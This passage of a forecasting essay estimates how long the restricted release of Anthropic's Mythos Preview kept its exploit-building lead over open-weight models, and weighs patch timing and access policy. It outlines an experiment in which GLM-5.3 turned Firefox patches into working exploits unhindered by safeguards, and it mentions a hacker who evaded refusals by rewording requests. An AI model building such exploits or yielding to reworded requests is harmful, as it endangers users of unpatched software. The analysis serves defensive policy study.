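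Call the lag *L* and the lead *G*. If open developers keep to their old pace, then *t* months after the announcement they will be where the closed trend was *L* months earlier. Mythos Preview is where the old trend would have been *G* months after the announcement. Open models match it when *t* − *L* = *G*, so the restriction lasts

*T* = *L* + *G*

or 13 to 14 months. Counted from 7 April 2026, that means May to June 2027. The 90% interval for the lead runs from 3 to 13 months, which widens the estimate to between 9 and 20 months, or January to December 2027.

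The old pace of progress may be the wrong assumption, because whatever made Mythos Preview so much better, such as more computing power or better training on code, may have been available to everyone at about the same time. In that case, open developers would stay the usual 6 to 7 months behind the frontier and match Mythos Preview between 7 October and 7 November 2026.

The truth could also lie in between. If open developers get a share *w* of the speed-up, then

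*T* = *L* + (1 − *w*)*G*

and a share of one half gives about ten months, or early February 2027.

These calculations assume that a single score can measure the ability to build exploits, that the lag is constant, that the closed models of February, which GLM-5.3 matched, were close to the trend, and that no new law or chip shortage intervenes. They also ignore the gaps between releases. From GLM-5.2 in June to Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, strong open-weight models for hacking came out about 47 days apart, so the first one above the mark would arrive about three weeks later than calculated, on average.

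Nobody could have made exactly this calculation in April, because Epoch AI did not publish the lead until June or the lag until October. The best figure for the lag then would have been AISI's internal measurement of 6 to 10 months for open models released in 2025. Adding a seven-month lead gives 13 to 17 months.

### Testing the two estimates

GLM-5.3, whose weights came out in late August, can't be used to tell whether the old pace or the faster one is right. Anthropic had not yet announced Mythos Preview six to seven months earlier, so either assumption would put GLM-5.3 near the level of February's closed models. Its Cyber-ECI score is also near that level. The two estimates differ only for open models released from October on.

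One result suggests both are too long. *GLM-5.3*, a post on the hosting company Donweb's blog, reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, apparently in Anthropic's tests. If both models made 410 attempts, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about half the time. By this measure, the restriction held for less than five months.

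But a test this size can't show that the models are equal. The counts are compatible with GLM-5.3's odds of success being anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.3 times Mythos Preview's. GLM-5.3 also did worse than Mythos Preview on ExploitGym and on Irregular's simulated attacks. The 50 of 410 result is a good reason to doubt that GLM-5.3 was far behind, but it isn't enough to conclude that the restriction had stopped holding in August.

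Kimi K3.1 Pro is the first real test of the two estimates. Its weights came out on 4 November, 6.9 months after the announcement and three days before the end of the period given by the faster estimate. If an outside tester finds that it matches Mythos Preview at building exploits, the faster estimate was almost exactly right. If it falls short, that estimate was wrong, and the slower one becomes much more likely.

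A sensible forecast on 5 December would therefore start with roughly even odds that Kimi K3.1 Pro had already ended the restriction. That figure is a judgement, because the main evidence is Moonshot's own score on its own test. If K3.1 Pro had not ended it, a match would probably come in 2027. At the old pace, there would be about an even chance of one by late May 2027, so the total probability by then is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. It should be a little higher, since open developers may have got some of the speed-up.

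Several events would change this forecast:

- A score of 57% or more for Kimi K3.1 Pro on ExploitBench, in CAISI's set-up, would end the restriction as of 4 November. A score of 40% would move nearly all of the probability into 2027.
- If the American chip rule really cut Chinese developers off from rented chips abroad, the later dates would become more likely.
- Distillation could bring the date forward, because developers can now buy access to comparable models with safeguards, such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.
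- A Chinese ban on releasing advanced weights abroad could delay an open-weight match for years.
- A theft of the weights would end the restriction for the thieves at once, and for everybody if they published them.

### Forecasts made in 2026

Most people who made public forecasts about Mythos Preview did not define the end point this carefully. The table marks five forecasts, starting with those by IAPS and by Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic. In June, Axios reported that Jie Tang, the founder of Z.ai, thought his company would probably have an open model to rival Anthropic's Fable before the end of the year. Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, expected the capability to spread "within a year or two", and Booz Allen estimated six months.

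| Forecast | Due | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IAPS: adversaries reach the level of Mythos Preview | November 2026 | right if Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3 counts; otherwise unknown |
| Cheng and colleagues: such models widely available | November 2026 to May 2027 | too slow for closed models; still running for open-weight ones |
| Jie Tang: a Z.ai open model rivals Fable | 31 December 2026 | not yet at building exploits |
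| Booz Allen: six months | mid-December 2026 at the earliest | not due |
| Dean Ball: a year or two | 2027 at the earliest | not due |

IAPS forecast an event that outsiders may never be able to rule out, because a Chinese laboratory or agency could have such a model and keep it secret. The Chinese company 360 Technology said in June that it had developed its own version of Mythos. Somebody could easily cite that announcement to call the forecast right, although it isn't a test result.

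The accuracy of the forecast by Cheng and colleagues depends on what "widely available" means. If a closed model with safeguards counts, one arrived much sooner than they expected, since GPT-5.6 Sol went on general sale in July, about two months after they wrote. For a model without safeguards, Kimi K3.1 Pro would fall at the start of their range.

Tang has an obvious interest in making his forecast and some control over whether it comes true. According to Z.ai's own figures, reported by eWeek, GLM-5.3 was still far behind Mythos 5 at building exploits. If Fable 5 is as good as Mythos 5, Z.ai had 26 days left to produce a considerably better model.

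These forecasts don't state probabilities, so readers can only mark them right, wrong or undecided. A forecast with a probability *p* can be scored, for example, as (*p* − *o*)<sup>2</sup>, where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. With a 70% probability on its date, IAPS would score 0.09 if right and 0.49 if wrong. After enough forecasts, the scores distinguish careful forecasters from lucky ones.

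### What the time is worth

The best case for a head start comes from Firefox. Mozilla fixed about as many security bugs in April as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mythos Preview was not the only reason, but Mozilla did finish the repairs, and browsers install most updates automatically.

Most software takes much longer. Someone has to find the flaw, the maintainer has to repair it, and every operator has to install the repair. Finders usually give maintainers up to 90 days before they publish. In most of the industrial sectors in the survey that IAPS cites, operators usually patch once a quarter or less often. Suppose that the repair takes 90 days and the slowest operator installs it 90 days later. If the restriction lasts *R* days, the only flaws sure to be closed in time are those found in the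 first

*R* − 180

days. If Kimi K3.1 Pro ended the restriction after 211 days, that leaves 31 days of useful searching. A restriction of 14 months, or 426 days, would leave 246. Doubling the length of the restriction makes it about eight times as useful to these operators, and one of less than six months guarantees them nothing.

Faster repairs have a similar effect. If maintainers and operators together needed 60 days instead of 180, a 211-day restriction would leave 151 days of useful searching instead of 31. Defenders have some control over repair time, unlike the length of the restriction.

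By 2 November, two days before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Anthropic knew of repairs for only about one in eight of the flaws it had reported. It may not have heard about every repair, but a large majority of the flaws were probably still unrepaired when the head start may have run out.

Some software will never benefit. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* points out that many older programs, and much of the software in household devices, have no security team, and that some of it can't be patched. Experts told Axios in *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) that for the next two to three years, attackers will automate before defenders see gains from AI. If they are right, even if the restriction on Mythos Preview held for 20 months, the longest estimate, it would end before defenders caught up.

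### Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

Security researchers call the time between publishing a fix and delivering it the patch gap. Ament and colleagues' Firefox experiment tested how well GLM-5.3 could exploit this gap.

Mozilla puts security fixes into Firefox's public source code before it ships them, and describes them as ordinary improvements. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) reports that, for each of six Firefox versions, researchers gave GLM-5.3 the program, a few simple tools and everything public on release day. They told the model to look for fixes that had not yet reached ordinary users, and did not intervene after that. GLM-5.3 worked out which changes concerned security and chose which flaws to use. To succeed, it had to build a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor doing anything except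 opening the page.

It succeeded on all six versions, each costing about $1,000 in computing. No provider's safeguards intervened, including Z.ai's. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise, but a criminal could describe it the same way.

The $1,000 excludes the cost of preparing the set-up, so an attacker's first success would cost more than later ones. Mozilla has also fixed the unpublished flaw that the latest attacks relied on, which should make the next attempt harder.

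The experiment still suggests that weekly updates, which Firefox and Chrome both now have, are too infrequent to protect users. GLM-5.3 needed between 12 and 48 hours to produce an exploit. If Mozilla published a fix just after one release and shipped it in the next, an attacker would have five days or more to use the exploit. If an operator patches quarterly, the attacker could have nearly three months.

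Real attackers are about as quick. Digital Today reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, and one in a program called Marimo after 9 hours and 41 minutes. Hido Cohen of the security company Dream told Axios about an attacker who built a working exploit for a critical flaw in nine hours and used it against government customers. He said most organisations need longer than that to convene the meeting that approves a patch. These cases are probably among the fastest, since slow attacks don't make the news, and nobody has measured a typical one. But an operator that patches quarterly would be too late even if the typical attacker took a month.

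Keeping bug details private helps less than it used to. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that the company ordinarily withholds its detailed bug reports for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. GLM-5.3 was able to work from the changed code without those reports. Closed-source programs are not safe either, since Anthropic has shown that Mythos could work from Windows updates without the source code. Epoch AI has not tried this with an open-weight model.

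Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they can ship them, and that they shorten the time between test versions and general release. The security researcher Himanshu Anand goes further in The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, arguing that the 90-day period for repairs no longer makes sense. That period is based partly on the assumption that whoever finds a flaw is probably the only person who has, which is much less likely when many people run similar models over the same code.

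### Whom to give access

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start. Fasano and colleagues say this worked, because trusted defenders found over 10,000 flaws before malicious actors had anything comparable. AISI similarly describes the lag of open models as time to prepare. The discovery of these flaws and the Firefox repairs are good evidence that some defenders used the extra months well.

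It is weaker evidence that keeping others out was necessary. A general release would also have given the model to Mozilla, along with thousands of projects that were never invited. The restriction helped only to the extent that attackers would have gained more from the model in those months than the excluded defenders. It was reasonable to expect this in April, because attackers need one working exploit while defenders need repairs that reach everyone. But nobody has measured which side would have gained more, and Epoch AI declines to say how open-weight models will affect the overall balance between attack and defence.

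Critics also object to the political effects of restriction. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that gated releases and export controls concentrate power in a few companies and American agencies, and may draw money and attention away from strengthening computer systems. The concern about concentrated power is serious, since Anthropic picked its own partners. The concern about money and attention doesn't count against restriction itself, because a government can pay for repairs while a company withholds a model, and a delay does little good without those repairs.

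Others favor releasing such models widely because the capability is already available. Their most striking evidence concerns an export ban on Fable 5 that was prompted by a demonstration of how to exploit one flaw. *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final* quotes a test in which eight other models produced the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model from the previous October, and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. If the ban was based on that demonstration, it was a response to something almost anyone could already do.

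One easy flaw is weak evidence about hard ones, however. Anthropic pointed out that no other model came close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, so the argument that the capability was already available was wrong about browser exploits in April. That argument was much stronger by December, when two companies were selling comparable models, though with safeguards.

Uren calls restriction unwinnable for a different reason. A model can't distinguish a criminal from a professional tester without information about who is asking and why. The hacker who broke into 14 companies got past the occasional refusal by rewording his request.

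Uren is probably right that no restriction will last, but in the same newsletter he defends police raids on criminal networks, whose effects are also temporary. The Bumblebee malware reappeared five months after the police disrupted it, and SystemBC returned within three. Uren still considers the raids worthwhile, because criminals lose time and money rebuilding and trust each other less afterwards. He compares the work to mowing a lawn. The same reasoning supports a temporary restriction on a model, provided that defenders use the time.

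A narrower policy would restrict only the building of exploits and let everyone search for flaws. The evidence favours this policy, because Mythos Preview's clearest lead was in building exploits. The large American developers have moved in this direction. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of building exploits, and offer the public filtered versions.

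This policy also limits defenders, who use exploits to confirm that a flaw is real. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks found that the model could combine several minor bugs into a serious attack, which helped them decide which minor bugs to fix first. A small open-source project that can search for flaws but not test them will have more false alarms to read and will find it harder to tell which flaws are urgent.

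Registration answers part of this objection, and part of Uren's, because a developer that knows its customer has some of the context that a single request lacks. But registration needs to be quick and cheap for small projects, or it will exclude the people with the fewest reviewers. It also does nothing about downloaded weights. jyn.dev's *a year to fix security* argues that anyone with some savings can already run GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller version of Z.ai's model, day and night and for any purpose. Restricting only exploits hinders defenders less than withholding the whole model, but both restrictions stop working on the day somebody publishes an equally capable open-weight model.
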